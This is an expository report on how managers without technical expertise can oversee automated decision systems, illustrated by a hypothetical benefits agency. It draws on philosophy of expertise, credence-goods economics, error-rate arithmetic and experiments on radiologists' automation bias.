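# Human oversight of automated decisions by people without technical expertise

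## What overseeing an automated decision requires

Human oversight of an automated decision means that a person watches what the software decides and can step in when it goes wrong. A decision is automated if software makes or largely determines it, whether that software follows fixed rules or is an AI agent that works through a task in many steps. Public agencies, hospitals, banks and employers rely on such systems to assess claims, read scans, set credit limits and shortlist applicants. Many of the people accountable for the results have no training in software or statistics and depend on colleagues who do.

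In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a manager in a benefits agency approves a system that scores every new claim from 0 to 100 for the likelihood that it contains an error or fraud. A caseworker sees the score, with a red flag on anything above 70, and decides whether to pay the claim or withhold the money. The manager is a former caseworker who knows the benefit rules well, but she cannot read the system's code or tell from validation statistics whether a test was sound. Two analysts on her staff can do both. They sample past claims, compare the scores with what investigators later found, and tell her each quarter whether the system still works.

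She is the accountable manager, who answers for the decisions and has authority to stop them but may be unable to judge them. The analysts are technical staff, who know how to test whether the system, or a given output, is right. The caseworkers are reviewers, people with or without technical skill who examine individual outputs and can overrule them.

The manager has the authority to suspend the system but cannot find out on her own whether she should. The analysts may know that she should, but they can only tell her. This division is common in organisations (few hospital directors read scans) and is hardly a fault in itself, but it means her oversight is only as good as the information she gets from the analysts and how well she interprets it.

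Oversight also requires two kinds of expertise. Subject expertise is knowledge of the field in which the decision is made, such as radiology or benefits law. System expertise is knowledge of how the software works and fails. A caseworker will see that a hold is wrong because the claimant's childcare costs count against her income, but will not know that the supplier trained the model on claims from before the rules changed. An analyst may know about the training data but miss the childcare costs. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) divide the work in the same way, with developers monitoring technical functions against benchmarks and experts in the field judging outputs from their knowledge of the context. The benefits manager has subject expertise but lacks system expertise. A manager brought in from another sector may lack both.

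Overseers can check automated decisions through case review, which goes through outputs one at a time, or system review, which examines the design, the data and the pattern of errors across many outputs. *Challenges of Human Oversight*, by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, records a talk in which the legal scholar Anne Lauber-Rönsberg pointed out that overseers may check every output or only selected samples, and that in some settings they look only when an affected person asks. But case review misses some faults however thorough it is. Suppose the score runs eight points too high for people with irregular earnings. Each file looks defensible, since irregular earnings do make errors more likely, and a caseworker could go through hundreds without noticing the problem. The extra eight points show up only when someone compares groups across thousands of claims.

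### How reviewers go wrong

A reviewer can defer to the software too much or too little. Automation bias is the tendency to accept wrong automated advice, or to miss a problem because the system raised no alert. A caseworker who holds a payment because the flag is red, although payslips in the file explain the discrepancy, makes an error of commission. If no flag appears and the caseworker pays without noticing that three claims share one bank account, that is an error of omission. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) note in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that the bias is most likely with systems that usually work, because it is then rational to attend to other things. A better scoring system may therefore make caseworkers less attentive. If nothing bad happens for a while, the reviewer develops what the psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey called "learned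 carelessness".

Algorithm aversion is the opposite failing, in which people reject correct automated advice. They do this when they trust the system too little or are too confident in themselves. Sterz and colleagues also mention that staff in badly designed jobs may overrule the software to feel needed.

Reviewers can miss wrong outputs or overturn correct ones, so measuring their performance takes more than one number. The hit rate is the share of the system's wrong outputs that a reviewer catches. The false-alarm rate is the share of its correct outputs that the reviewer overturns. The override rate is the share of all outputs that the reviewer changes, rightly or wrongly. The override rate is the easiest of the three to get from an agency's records, because nobody has to establish whether each output was correct, but it can be badly misleading. Suppose 50 of 1,000 outputs are wrong and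 two caseworkers each change 50 outputs. The first changes 40 wrong outputs and 10 correct ones, for a hit rate of 80 percent and a false-alarm rate of about 1 percent. The second changes 5 wrong outputs and 45 correct ones, for a hit rate of 10 percent and a false-alarm rate of nearly 5 percent. Both have an override rate of 5 percent, so a manager who sees only that rate will think they perform equally well.

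### What the overseer needs, and what she can borrow

Sterz and colleagues take the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and they argue that a person must meet four conditions to do this reliably: causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. In their account, an overseer is effective if and only if she meets all four to a degree that suits the context. They do not include competence as a condition, but they add that someone without it is unlikely to meet the four for long.

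Causal power is the ability to make a difference to the system or its effects. The overseer of a factory robot may need a stop button, while the overseer of a tool that ranks university applicants may only need to be able to disregard the ranking and report the problem to the supplier. An option does not count if it doesn't work in practice, for example because the stop button is broken or colleagues ignore whatever the overseer does. The benefits manager has most of this power by virtue of her office, but she depends on other people to cut the feed, bring back the old manual queue and find staff to work it, and organisations are often vague about these steps. In ISACA's *AI Pulse Poll Reveals Rampant Uncertainty on Enterprise Landscape* (2026), a poll by a professional association for IT audit and security, 56 percent of respondents did not know how quickly they could halt an AI system after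 a security incident, while 32 percent believed they could do it within an hour.

She falls short on epistemic access, meaning sufficient knowledge of the situation in which she has to decide. According to Sterz and colleagues, this usually includes knowing what the system is doing and what state it is in, which risks and benefits exist, how one can intervene, what each intervention would bring about, and which of those results is best. She cannot establish the first of these herself, but the last is more a matter for her than for the analysts. Whether a fortnight of late payments is worse than a thousand wrongful holds is a question about claimants and public duty, and the four conditions allow for normative and social knowledge of that sort. She needs to know only enough to achieve the purpose. That doesn't require being able to repeat the analysts' calculation, but she does have to know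 that the scores run too high for people with irregular earnings, and roughly how much disruption suspending the system would cause. She can know both because the analysts have told her, provided that they are right and that she has good reason to believe them.

Self-control is the ability to settle on a course of action and carry it through. People lose it when they are exhausted or when their work is so dull that their minds wander, as might happen to someone supervising a fleet of driverless vehicles in which nothing ever happens. Overseers can't get self-control from someone else, but a manager without technical knowledge is at no disadvantage to an engineer here. Her caseworkers, who have a full queue and a few minutes per file, are probably more likely to lose it than she is. She can help them because she has a say in how long the queue is.

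She must also bring her own fitting intentions, meaning a real wish to reduce the risk, weighed against the other interests at stake. Conflicting roles can undermine these intentions. Sterz and colleagues describe a personnel manager who must prevent unfairness in an automated hiring tool and also invite only the best candidates. These duties conflict when the only remedy for unfairness is to invite people with apparently weaker scores. A benefits manager with a savings target for fraud faces a similar conflict. Accountability may help, because people who expect to explain themselves pay more attention. But reviewers who must file a report after each override may let a bad output stand if they doubt they could justify overriding it.

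If she relies on what the analysts know, their intentions matter as much as hers. If one of them built the scoring system, he has a motive to find it sound. If both work from a test file that the supplier prepared, their agreement adds little, because a flaw in the file will mislead them both. Both cases lack independence, which is a checker's freedom from the pressures, information and mistakes of whoever is being checked.

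The four conditions are hard to apply to an arrangement like this one because Sterz and her co-authors wrote them for an individual. In the benefits agency, only the manager has the power and only the analysts have the knowledge, so on a strict reading nobody there is an effective overseer. Nor, on that reading, is anyone morally responsible for the risk, since they define moral responsibility as the combination of causal power, epistemic access and self-control. They allow several people to be responsible at once, but only if each meets the conditions separately. Group responsibility would need an adapted definition, which they think is possible but do not work out. A simpler solution is for the manager to come to know what the analysts have found. Whether that happens in practice is an empirical question, and their paper is conceptual. They also deliberately leave open how much knowledge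 is "sufficient", which is the main question for an overseer who takes the technical part on trust.

### How common the gap is

Surveys of company boards give some idea of how many senior people are in the manager's position. Deloitte's *Governance of AI* surveyed 695 people in 56 countries in January and February 2025, of whom 84 percent were board members and the rest senior executives. Sixty-six percent said their boards had "limited to no knowledge or experience" with AI, down from 79 percent in a mid-2024 survey. The improvement may be real, but the earlier sample was smaller and Deloitte did not report surveying the same people both times. The figures are also nearly two years old, though more recent data do not suggest that the problem has gone away. In the 2026 survey reported in PwC's *Board oversight of AI transformation*, 71 percent of directors named AI as the board capability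 most in need of strengthening.

These numbers have limits. Deloitte sells advice on the gap it measured, and board members are far above the managers who sign off a particular system. Most importantly, nobody tested what the respondents knew. BCG's *CEOs and Boards Are Aligned on AI in Theory* (2026), a survey of 351 chief executives and 274 board members in March 2026, shows how much that matters. Three-quarters of the board members rated their understanding of AI as equal to or better than their peers', while nearly 40 percent of the chief executives thought that boards lacked an informed view of how AI was changing growth strategy. Directors can know as much as their peers and still know very little if their peers are also poorly informed. Deloitte's 66 percent therefore suggests that the gap is common but is a poor guide to its exact size.

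### Where the oversight happens

An organisation can make up for one person's lack of knowledge by dividing oversight among several people. In a paper that grew out of a 2025 research seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany, Gaube and colleagues propose at least three layers of oversight. Real-time oversight deals with single outputs before they do harm, as when a radiologist corrects an AI-generated report on one patient. Systemic oversight follows the system over many cases to prevent future harm, as when a designer notices that a model's performance is drifting and retrains it. Compliance oversight enforces rules and contracts. In their example, a hospital compliance officer acts on patient reports and orders developers to retrain a model.

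People in each layer repeatedly monitor, assess the risk, decide and intervene. They must also pass what they find to the other layers. A radiologist who overrides a wrong finding protects one patient. If she also reports the pattern, clinical safety officers can investigate it, a governance committee can restrict the tool to certain groups of patients, and the clinical lead can suspend it. The layers are roles, so one person may fill several.

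At the benefits agency, the caseworkers do the real-time oversight, the analysts do the systemic oversight, and whoever audits the agency against its legal duties handles compliance. In the European Union, those duties include assigning oversight to competent, trained people with authority. The manager does little of the daily monitoring in any layer. Her role is closest to the clinical lead's because she acts on what others report to her, so the connections between layers matter at least as much to her as the layers themselves. Dividing the work also creates a risk at those connections. When Gaube and colleagues applied their scheme to a hiring system with two formally appointed overseers, writing down the roles exposed a risk that responsibility would become diffuse between the two. They also warn that relying on AI can erode the expertise needed to oversee it. They tested whether the scheme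 was workable in four fields, including air traffic control and automated insulin delivery, but did not measure whether organisations that follow it catch more errors.

Suppose, finally, that one of the two analysts tells the manager that the scores are unfair to people with irregular earnings, and the other replies that the sample was too small to show anything. How much her oversight achieves now depends on whether experts can catch the system's errors at all, whether a manager who is not an expert can tell which expert to believe, and whether the agency acts on the answer if she believes the right one. Evidence that answers one of these questions may not answer the others.

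## Theory: judging work one cannot do, and when a human check helps

When two analysts disagree about a scoring system, their manager has to decide which one to believe without being able to repeat either one's work. Her choice is even harder when an analyst says the software is wrong and the supplier's test report indicates that it is right. Philosophers and economists studied this kind of dependence long before software made decisions, and they disagree about how much a layperson can do. Whether it helps to have a person check the software is a separate question, and largely a matter of arithmetic.

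### Can a novice choose between experts?

In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) asked whether someone who remains a novice can have good reason to trust one expert over a rival. Plato raised the same worry when he had Socrates wonder whether a man can tell a real doctor from an impostor. The philosopher John Hardwig had argued that a layperson's trust in an expert is necessarily blind, because she lacks the expert's reasons. Goldman replied that she can still have her own reasons for thinking that one expert's reasons are better than the other's. He considered five possible sources for them: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, credentials and other appraisals by third parties, the experts' interests, and their track records.

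Suppose the analyst who found that scores run eight points too high for people with irregular earnings now wants to suspend the system. The system continues to flag these claimants, and the supplier reports an overall accuracy of 98 percent. The software cannot produce arguments, so the supplier's engineers argue in its defense.

Their arguments give the manager limited help, because most of the premises are what Goldman calls esoteric, meaning that only an expert can check them. If the analyst claims to have allowed properly for the size of the claims and the supplier denies it, she cannot tell who is right. But she can see whether each side answers the other's objections. If the analyst objects that the test file contains no claims from after the rules changed, and the supplier just repeats the 98 percent figure, she can see without knowing statistics that the objection is unanswered. Goldman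 treats doing better in debate in this way as a fallible sign of greater expertise. He is warier of quick, smooth answers, which a coached witness can also give. In *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* (2024), the philosopher Neil Levy goes further and expects well-prepared debaters to outshine genuine experts every time, unless the experts are also skilled debaters. A supplier's engineer may have practised answering the same objection at twenty other agencies. The manager can reduce that advantage by conducting the exchange in writing and concentrating on points she can check, such as the dates of the claims in the test file.

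Agreement among experts seems more promising, but Goldman shows that its value depends on how they came to agree. Suppose an analyst would report a fault 80 percent of the time if it existed and 20 percent of the time if it did not. Her report multiplies the odds of a fault by four, so a manager who started at even odds should put the probability at 80 percent. If a second analyst with the same record independently reaches the same finding, the odds quadruple again and the probability rises to 94 percent. But if he endorses whatever she reports, whether or not the fault exists, the probability stays at 80 percent. His agreement also adds nothing if he endorses 40 percent of her true reports and 40 percent of her false ones. It adds something only if he is more likely to agree when she is right, which he can be if he works from his own data or checks her reasoning for objections she missed.

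By this reasoning, five consultants who all relied on the supplier's report count as one opinion, and so do 10,000 scores from one model. Levy objects that it takes expertise to judge whether experts are independent. Scientists constantly rely on one another for good reason, and an outsider can't easily tell this from herding. That is a serious difficulty for a citizen reading about climate science, but a manager can arrange independence instead of having to detect it. She can give the second analyst a fresh sample of claims and not tell him what the first one found.

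Credentials are also a form of agreement, since a degree means that established experts found someone competent. They help the manager exclude impostors, but both sides in her dispute are well qualified, and no degree covers how to score irregular earnings. Levy adds that anyone who relies on third parties' appraisals must decide which third parties to trust, which was the original problem. A certificate for the software has the same weakness, and the tests behind it may have used another agency's claimants.

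Interests are easier for an outsider to see. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38 percent of the studies with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5 percent of those with drug-company sponsors. The supplier stands to lose a contract if the agency suspends the system, while the analyst draws the same salary either way, so the manager has reason to give the analyst more weight. If both sides had something at stake, as Levy thinks is common in disputes that persist, she would need to know how far each interest distorts the work, which takes expertise. A motive also doesn't prove that a test was wrong. The studies sponsored by drug companies may have reached fewer unfavourable conclusions because they tested more promising drugs.

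### Track records, and which record to ask for

Goldman thought that track records might be the novice's best evidence, because anybody may later be able to check a claim that only experts can assess today. Few people can say now whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to tell. Someone who is repeatedly right about such things, when there were many ways to be wrong, must know something others don't. The people she has trained or vouches for then deserve some trust too.

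Levy replies that a driver whose car stops can tell that the mechanic is able to fit new brake pads, but not whether the old ones needed replacing. Benefits agencies have similarly incomplete evidence about their decisions. An agency learns that a hold was wrong when a claimant appeals and wins, but if the claimant gives up, the hold stays in the records as an unchallenged decision. An improper payment that nobody investigates also looks the same as a proper one. The manager will therefore get a misleadingly good record unless someone investigates a random sample of claims, including claims that the system passed.

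She also needs to ask how often the analyst proved right when he disagreed with the system in the past. The supplier's 98 percent accuracy figure covers all claims, and the analyst doesn't dispute most of those decisions, so the system can be that accurate overall and still be wrong in most of the cases where he objects. If no record of past disagreements exists, she can start one. She can ask him and the supplier to predict how many of the next 100 held claims from people with irregular earnings the investigators will clear, then compare both predictions with the result.

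Levy concludes that Goldman's tests allow people to extend the trust they already have to new people and new claims, but can't help them when they have no idea whom to trust or already trust the wrong side. The manager's case partly supports him, since the predictions settle nothing unless she trusts the investigators. But his main examples are public controversies over climate change and COVID-19, in which an ordinary reader cannot commission a test and, at least on climate, interested parties have worked to obscure the record. A manager can commission a test because she has authority over the files and the staff. Levy's pessimism seems overdone when the truth about a decision comes out within weeks, but it is probably justified when the truth takes years to come out or never does.

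### When the buyer never finds out

Economists have studied what experts do when their customers can't judge the result. With a credence good, such as a car repair or a medical treatment, the seller knows better than the buyer what the buyer needs, and the buyer often can't judge the quality even afterwards. *The Economics of Credence Goods*, by Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, contrasts such goods with clothes, which buyers can inspect before they pay, and wine, which they can learn about by drinking it. An assurance that a scoring system works is also a credence good.

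Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, describe three ways a seller can exploit such a buyer: undertreatment, overtreatment and overcharging. A consultant who audits the scoring system could undertreat by running a cursory test when the agency needs a thorough one, overtreat by rebuilding the whole system when a small correction would do, or overcharge by billing for tests he never ran. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer (2020), in *Credence goods in the literature*, reviewed the field studies and found that many sellers do exploit their customers. In one study, a patient who needed no dental treatment visited 180 Swiss dentists, and 50 of them recommended some. In another, more than half of the repairs mechanics made for undercover customers were unnecessary.

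The buyer can use the remedies without becoming an expert. Dulleck and Kerschbamer open with the advice to have a mechanic put the replaced part in the trunk, which proves that he replaced it and may let the owner see whether it was defective. The manager can likewise ask for the list of sampled claims and the result for each. The list helps her detect overcharging, but she still cannot tell whether the test was the one she needed. To judge that, she has to look at what the expert gains. In Dulleck and Kerschbamer's model, the market removes the incentive to cheat under three conditions: customers are alike, a customer who has had a diagnosis is in effect committed to the repair, and she can either verify the work or hold the expert liable for doing too little. Where she can verify the work, prices settle so that the seller earns the same margin on a small job as on a large one, so he has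 no reason to recommend the wrong one.

A salaried analyst is close to that position and gains little from overtreatment, but he may gain from undertreatment because a thorough test is more work. Separating diagnosis from treatment also helps, as when doctors prescribe drugs and pharmacies sell them. The firm that tests the scoring system should therefore not be the one that would rebuild it.

This theory covers only part of the manager's problem. The owner of a badly repaired car notices that it still won't start, but a faulty scoring system may show no sign of failure, so it is hard to hold anyone liable for an inadequate test. The theory is also mainly about dishonesty. Dulleck and Kerschbamer set aside differences in experts' ability to diagnose problems, but an honest analyst can be wrong, and better incentives will not necessarily reveal the mistake.

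### Formal and real authority

Even if the analyst is honest and able, the manager may decide less than her title suggests. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. In its model, a principal hires an agent to look for worthwhile projects, and each can put effort into finding out what the projects are worth. If the principal finds out, she picks the project she prefers, whatever the agent recommends. If only the agent finds out, he recommends his own favourite, and she approves it because their aims are similar enough to make it acceptable and she might pick something worse herself. If neither finds out, they do nothing. If the principal has a 10 percent chance of finding out and the agent has an 80 percent chance, she makes 10 percent of the decisions herself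 and he effectively makes 72 percent, even though she has all the formal authority. In the other 18 percent of cases, nothing happens.

Her rubber-stamping is rational in this model, so telling her to be more vigilant will not stop it. She does more of it when she has more activities to supervise and when decisions are urgent. Learning more herself also has a drawback, because an agent who expects her to overrule him has less reason to investigate. Aghion and Tirole find that an organisation does best with somewhat overloaded managers, since overload makes a promise not to interfere credible. The agent may also withhold information that would help her investigate, unless he expects to gain more from a well-informed superior than from getting his own way. He is most likely to withhold it when their aims diverge. An analyst who thinks the manager cares mainly about her savings target may give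 her a bare recommendation and leave out material that could lead her to a different one.

In Aghion and Tirole's model, the principal and agent do nothing if they are both ignorant, but automated decisions continue by default. At the benefits agency, the scores keep going out, so a manager who does nothing because she does not know what to do has in effect accepted them. The analyst's knowledge changes nothing until he persuades her, and much of the real authority lies with whoever chose the scoring model and set the flag at 70.

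The benefits manager can still use her formal authority to get information. Aghion and Tirole point out in a footnote that if some projects would do harm, and the agent can prove what he knows, an uninformed principal can withhold approval until the agent shows that his proposal is harmless. The manager could require a new test on claimants with irregular earnings before renewing the system each quarter. This works only if she, or someone she trusts, can verify the evidence.

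### When a check removes more errors than it adds

Believing the right expert does the agency no good if expert checking fails to improve the decisions, and it can make them worse. Suppose the system makes N decisions and gets a share p of them wrong. A reviewer looks at all of them, with a hit rate of h and a false-alarm rate of f. He removes Nph errors, but he also creates N(1 − p)f new ones by overturning decisions that were right. If every error he overturns ends up corrected, the total falls only when ph is greater than (1 − p)f, which is the same as

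h/f > (1 − p)/p

The right-hand side is the number of correct decisions for every wrong one. If 2 percent of 10,000 decisions are wrong, there are 200 errors and 9,800 correct decisions, so the threshold is 49. A skilled reviewer with a hit rate of 70 percent and a false-alarm rate of 1 percent has a ratio of 70. He misses 60 errors and reverses 98 correct decisions, which leaves 158 errors. An unskilled reviewer with a hit rate of 25 percent and a false-alarm rate of 3 percent has a ratio of about 8. He misses 150 errors and reverses 294 correct decisions, which leaves 444 errors, more than the 200 the agency would have had without a reviewer.

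In terms of disagreements, the condition is that review reduces the number of errors exactly when a reviewer who overturns the system is more likely to be right than wrong. The skilled reviewer overturns 238 decisions and is right in 140 of them, or 59 percent. The unskilled reviewer overturns 344 and is right in 50, or 15 percent. The manager needed this same percentage to choose between her analyst and the supplier. She can estimate it from a sample of overturned decisions without knowing p, h or f, provided that someone can determine the correct decision in each case.

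Checking becomes harder to justify as the system improves. At an error rate of 0.2 percent, only 20 decisions are wrong and the threshold rises to 499. The skilled reviewer now misses 6 errors and adds about 100, so the total rises from 20 to about 106. The hit rate may also fall. In *Detection of false positives by human reviewers depends on the face recognition* (2026), a study of people checking matches made by commercial software, stricter security settings left fewer false matches, but the remaining ones were harder for reviewers to detect. Sterz and colleagues mention the related irony that the people whose imperfections a system was meant to overcome end up overseeing it.

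The calculation so far treats a missed error and a wrong reversal as equally bad. If a missed error is k times as bad, the threshold is divided by k. For the unskilled reviewer, review becomes worthwhile when k reaches about 6. A value that high might be justified if a missed error is a wrongful hold that leaves a family without its rent money, and a wrong reversal is only a small overpayment that the agency can recover. The analysts can estimate h and f, but the manager should set k because it is a judgement about harm.

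If there are only two options, such as paying a claim or holding it, a reviewer who overturns an error also corrects it. This often isn't true if he has to work out an amount. If the skilled reviewer corrects only 70 percent of the 140 errors he catches, he removes 98 and adds 98, so the agency gains nothing. Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, distinguish arrangements in which a person can only stop the process or let it run from those in which the person's answer shapes the result. Recognising an error can take less ability than doing the task, so someone who could not do the work may still be able to stop the process, but somebody else must then finish the job.

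### Skill and caution

A reviewer can raise his hit rate by overturning more decisions, without becoming more skilled. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026), which sets out a formal model of checking, notes that he should reject everything if false alarms do no harm. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of language models as overseers, mentions a hit rate of 99 percent alongside a false-alarm rate of 58 percent. An overseer with those rates would catch 198 of the 200 errors in the benefits agency's 10,000 decisions, but would wrongly overturn nearly 5,700 correct ones.

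Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply signal detection theory, a framework for decisions based on noisy evidence, to human oversight, which they argue cannot be effective unless people detect errors reliably. They distinguish a reviewer's sensitivity, his ability to detect errors, from his response bias, his tendency to report an error given the evidence he perceives. In the standard model, every output seems wrong to him to some degree, and he overturns those that seem wrong enough to pass his threshold. Wrong outputs seem more wrong on average than correct ones, but the two groups overlap, so if he lowers the threshold, he catches more errors and raises more false alarms. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the averages of the two groups in standard deviations. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026),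 a paper on tests of how well people work with AI, gives the usual formula, d′ = z(h) − z(f), where h is the share of wrong outputs he overturns, f is the share of correct outputs he overturns, and z converts a rate into a position on the normal curve.

The skilled reviewer in the example has a d′ of about 2.9 and the unskilled reviewer about 1.2. Extra caution will hardly help the unskilled reviewer. If he cut his false-alarm rate to 1 in 10,000, he would exceed the threshold of 49, but his hit rate would drop to 0.6 percent. He would catch about one of the 200 errors and wrongly reverse about one correct decision. Caution helps the skilled reviewer more. When only 20 decisions in 10,000 are wrong, he could overturn only those he is nearly sure about. With a false-alarm rate of 2 in 10,000, he would still catch about a quarter of the errors and leave 17 wrong decisions in total, compared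 with 106 at his old false-alarm rate.

A manager who knows only that too many errors get through cannot tell whether her caseworkers lack sensitivity or are too reluctant to intervene. Telling them to be more critical lowers their threshold for intervening, which may add more errors than it removes. Langer and colleagues consider how the task, the system and the person each affect sensitivity and bias, and Benk and Miller (2026) examine how interface design shifts the threshold.

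A reviewer also needs a standard of fairness before he can detect unfair outputs. Two caseworkers may agree on every fact about a claimant with irregular earnings and still disagree about whether her high score is an error. One may think that people with equal risk should get equal scores, and the other that wrongful holds should be equally common in every group. Until the agency chooses a standard, nobody can calculate either caseworker's hit rate. Choosing one doesn't require technical knowledge, though the manager may need the analysts to explain what each standard would mean in practice.

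Once she has a standard, she can have someone plant cases with known answers among a reviewer's ordinary files. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* warns that a test that counts only the errors caught rewards reviewers for being suspicious, and recommends including true but surprising statements alongside the errors. In a benefits office, those would be valid claims that look odd. Scores on small tests also need adjusting, usually by adding half to the number of errors found and one to the number planted, so a reviewer who finds all five errors scores 92 percent instead of 100. *Beyond Accuracy* also recorded whether an overseer named the right fault, since a generally suspicious overseer will catch some errors by accident.

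### Choosing what to check

Technical staff may do more good by choosing which decisions others check than by checking them all. Suppose the analysts flag 400 of the 10,000 decisions, including 150 of the 200 errors. The flagged group then has 250 correct decisions and 150 wrong ones, so the threshold falls from 49 to less than 2, and even the unskilled reviewer easily exceeds it. The 50 errors that the analysts did not flag remain regardless of the review.

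| Arrangement | Decisions reviewed | Errors missed | Correct decisions reversed | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 0 | 200 | 0 | 200 |
| Unskilled reviewer, all decisions | 10,000 | 150 | 294 | 444 |
| Skilled reviewer, all decisions | 10,000 | 60 | 98 | 158 |
| Unskilled reviewer, flagged decisions | 400 | 162.5 | 7.5 | 170 |
| Skilled reviewer, flagged decisions | 400 | 95 | 2.5 | 97.5 |

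With flags, the unskilled reviewer does nearly as well as a skilled reviewer who reads everything, and he reads one file for every 25 the skilled reviewer reads. But he depends entirely on the analysts who choose the 400 files. If they leave and he goes back to reading every file, errors rise from 170 to 444.

Even a perfect reviewer of the flagged cases would miss the 50 errors outside that group. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of the US food-benefit programme, compares reviewing only AI-flagged cases with a combined approach that adds ordinary review of unflagged cases. When reviewers corrected 60 percent of the real errors among the flagged cases, 17 jurisdictions reached the target with flags alone and 24 with the combined approach. When they corrected all of them, the numbers were 21 and 27. Failed corrections weakened the combined approach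 more than missed flags did, because a flagged case got no ordinary review afterwards, while an unflagged case could still get one. An agency that relies on flags should therefore sample both the unflagged decisions and the flagged ones its reviewers have already handled.

### When a second checker helps

A second reviewer may catch what the first one misses. If each misses 30 percent of errors and their misses are independent, both will miss 0.3 × 0.3, or 9 percent. If they miss the same errors, both will miss 30 percent and the second reviewer adds only expense. If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, both will miss 19.5 percent. Goldman's analysis of agreement among experts rests on the same point, that a second opinion is worth something only if it is likely to differ when the first is wrong.

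Reviewers miss the same errors if they had the same training or know each other's verdicts, which is why safety-critical industries have rules on a checker's independence. They may also miss the same errors because some cases are hard for everyone. A caseworker who sees the score before reading the claim is not independent of the system either. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) found that people and AI were more accurate together when they judged separately and their answers were combined than when the AI advised the people. Two checkers with different knowledge can do even better than 9 percent. A caseworker who understands childcare costs and an analyst who understands the training data tend to miss different errors, so in principle they could catch everything between them.

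A second reviewer also raises false alarms, so the agency must decide what happens when reviewers disagree. Suppose two independent reviewers, both as skilled as the one in the example, read all 10,000 decisions at the 2 percent error rate. If either can overturn a decision, they miss only 18 errors but reverse about 195 correct decisions. That leaves 213 errors, more than the 200 with no review. If both must agree, they miss 102 errors and reverse about one correct decision, leaving 103 errors, compared with 158 for one reviewer alone. Requiring agreement is therefore better if the two kinds of mistake are equally bad. If a missed error is more than about 2.3 times as bad as a wrong reversal, letting either reviewer overturn a decision is better. Under both rules, adding a second reviewer who copies the first doesn't change the result.

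## Experiments: whether expertise helps people catch wrong automated advice

The earlier arithmetic used invented figures for the skilled reviewer, who caught 70 percent of a system's errors and reversed 1 percent of its correct decisions. To measure real rates, experimenters give people a task with automated advice, make some of the advice wrong, and count how often people follow it. If expertise protects against wrong advice, experts should follow it less often than novices.

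The method goes back to flight simulation. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students monitor instruments in a simulated flight task. Some students had a computer aid that was very reliable but not perfect. Students without the aid did better at monitoring. Students with the aid missed events it failed to announce and followed its wrong recommendations even when other, fully reliable instruments contradicted them. None of the students was a pilot, so the experiment didn't test whether training would have helped.

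### Experience with the subject

Breast imaging provides the clearest comparison of novices and experts. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed an AI system had produced. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was right, all three experience groups rated about 80 percent of the images correctly. When it was wrong, the inexperienced radiologists were correct 19.8 percent of the time, the moderately experienced 24.8 percent and the very experienced 45.5 percent.

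Experience helped a good deal, but even the best group got more than half of these images wrong. The study compared wrong suggestions only with right ones, so it doesn't show how many of the 12 images the same people would have misread without a suggestion.

The figures also allow a rough test of whether the radiologists improved on the suggestions. A reader who accepted every suggestion would have been right on 28 of the 40 test images, or 70 percent. The last column below shows each group's average accuracy, weighted by the 28 right and 12 wrong suggestions.

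| Reader | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong | Correct over all 40 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% |
| Accepts every suggestion | 100% | 0% | 70% |

Only the very experienced radiologists did better than blind acceptance, and only just, because they also departed from about 18 percent of the correct suggestions. If the suggestions had been wrong one time in ten and these radiologists had behaved the same way, they would have scored about 79 percent and blind acceptance 90. (The tally is a strict one, since any departure from the correct category counts as an error, even if it would have made no difference to the patient.)

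Experience gave fuller protection in a smaller study of brain scans. Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025), in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, had nine readers look for aneurysms, bulges in an artery that can burst, on 20 scans. Everyone read each scan twice, once with a commercial AI tool and once without, at least four weeks apart. On ten of the scans, the tool marked something harmless as an aneurysm. The three least experienced readers were residents with no more than a year in neuroradiology. Without the tool, they were certain in 19 of 30 readings that the harmless spot was not an aneurysm, compared with only 7 of 30 with it. They recommended 21 follow-up MRI scans for these spots when using the tool and 9 without it. The three board-certified neuroradiologists were certain in 19 of 30 readings both with the tool and without it.

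Three readers are too few to show that neuroradiologists are immune to wrong advice from the tool. The tool raised the share of real aneurysms that residents found from 69 to 100 percent, slightly above the neuroradiologists' 97 percent. But the residents' specificity, the share of healthy patients they correctly cleared, fell from 81 to 66 percent, although a drop of that size could be due to chance in such a small sample. Counting only missed aneurysms would make the residents look as good as specialists and would hide any increase in false alarms.

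*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026), a breast-imaging study, also found that training level mattered. The odds of automation bias were about 90% lower among residents at the higher of two training levels. However, the study had only 20 residents, who worked from written case descriptions instead of images.

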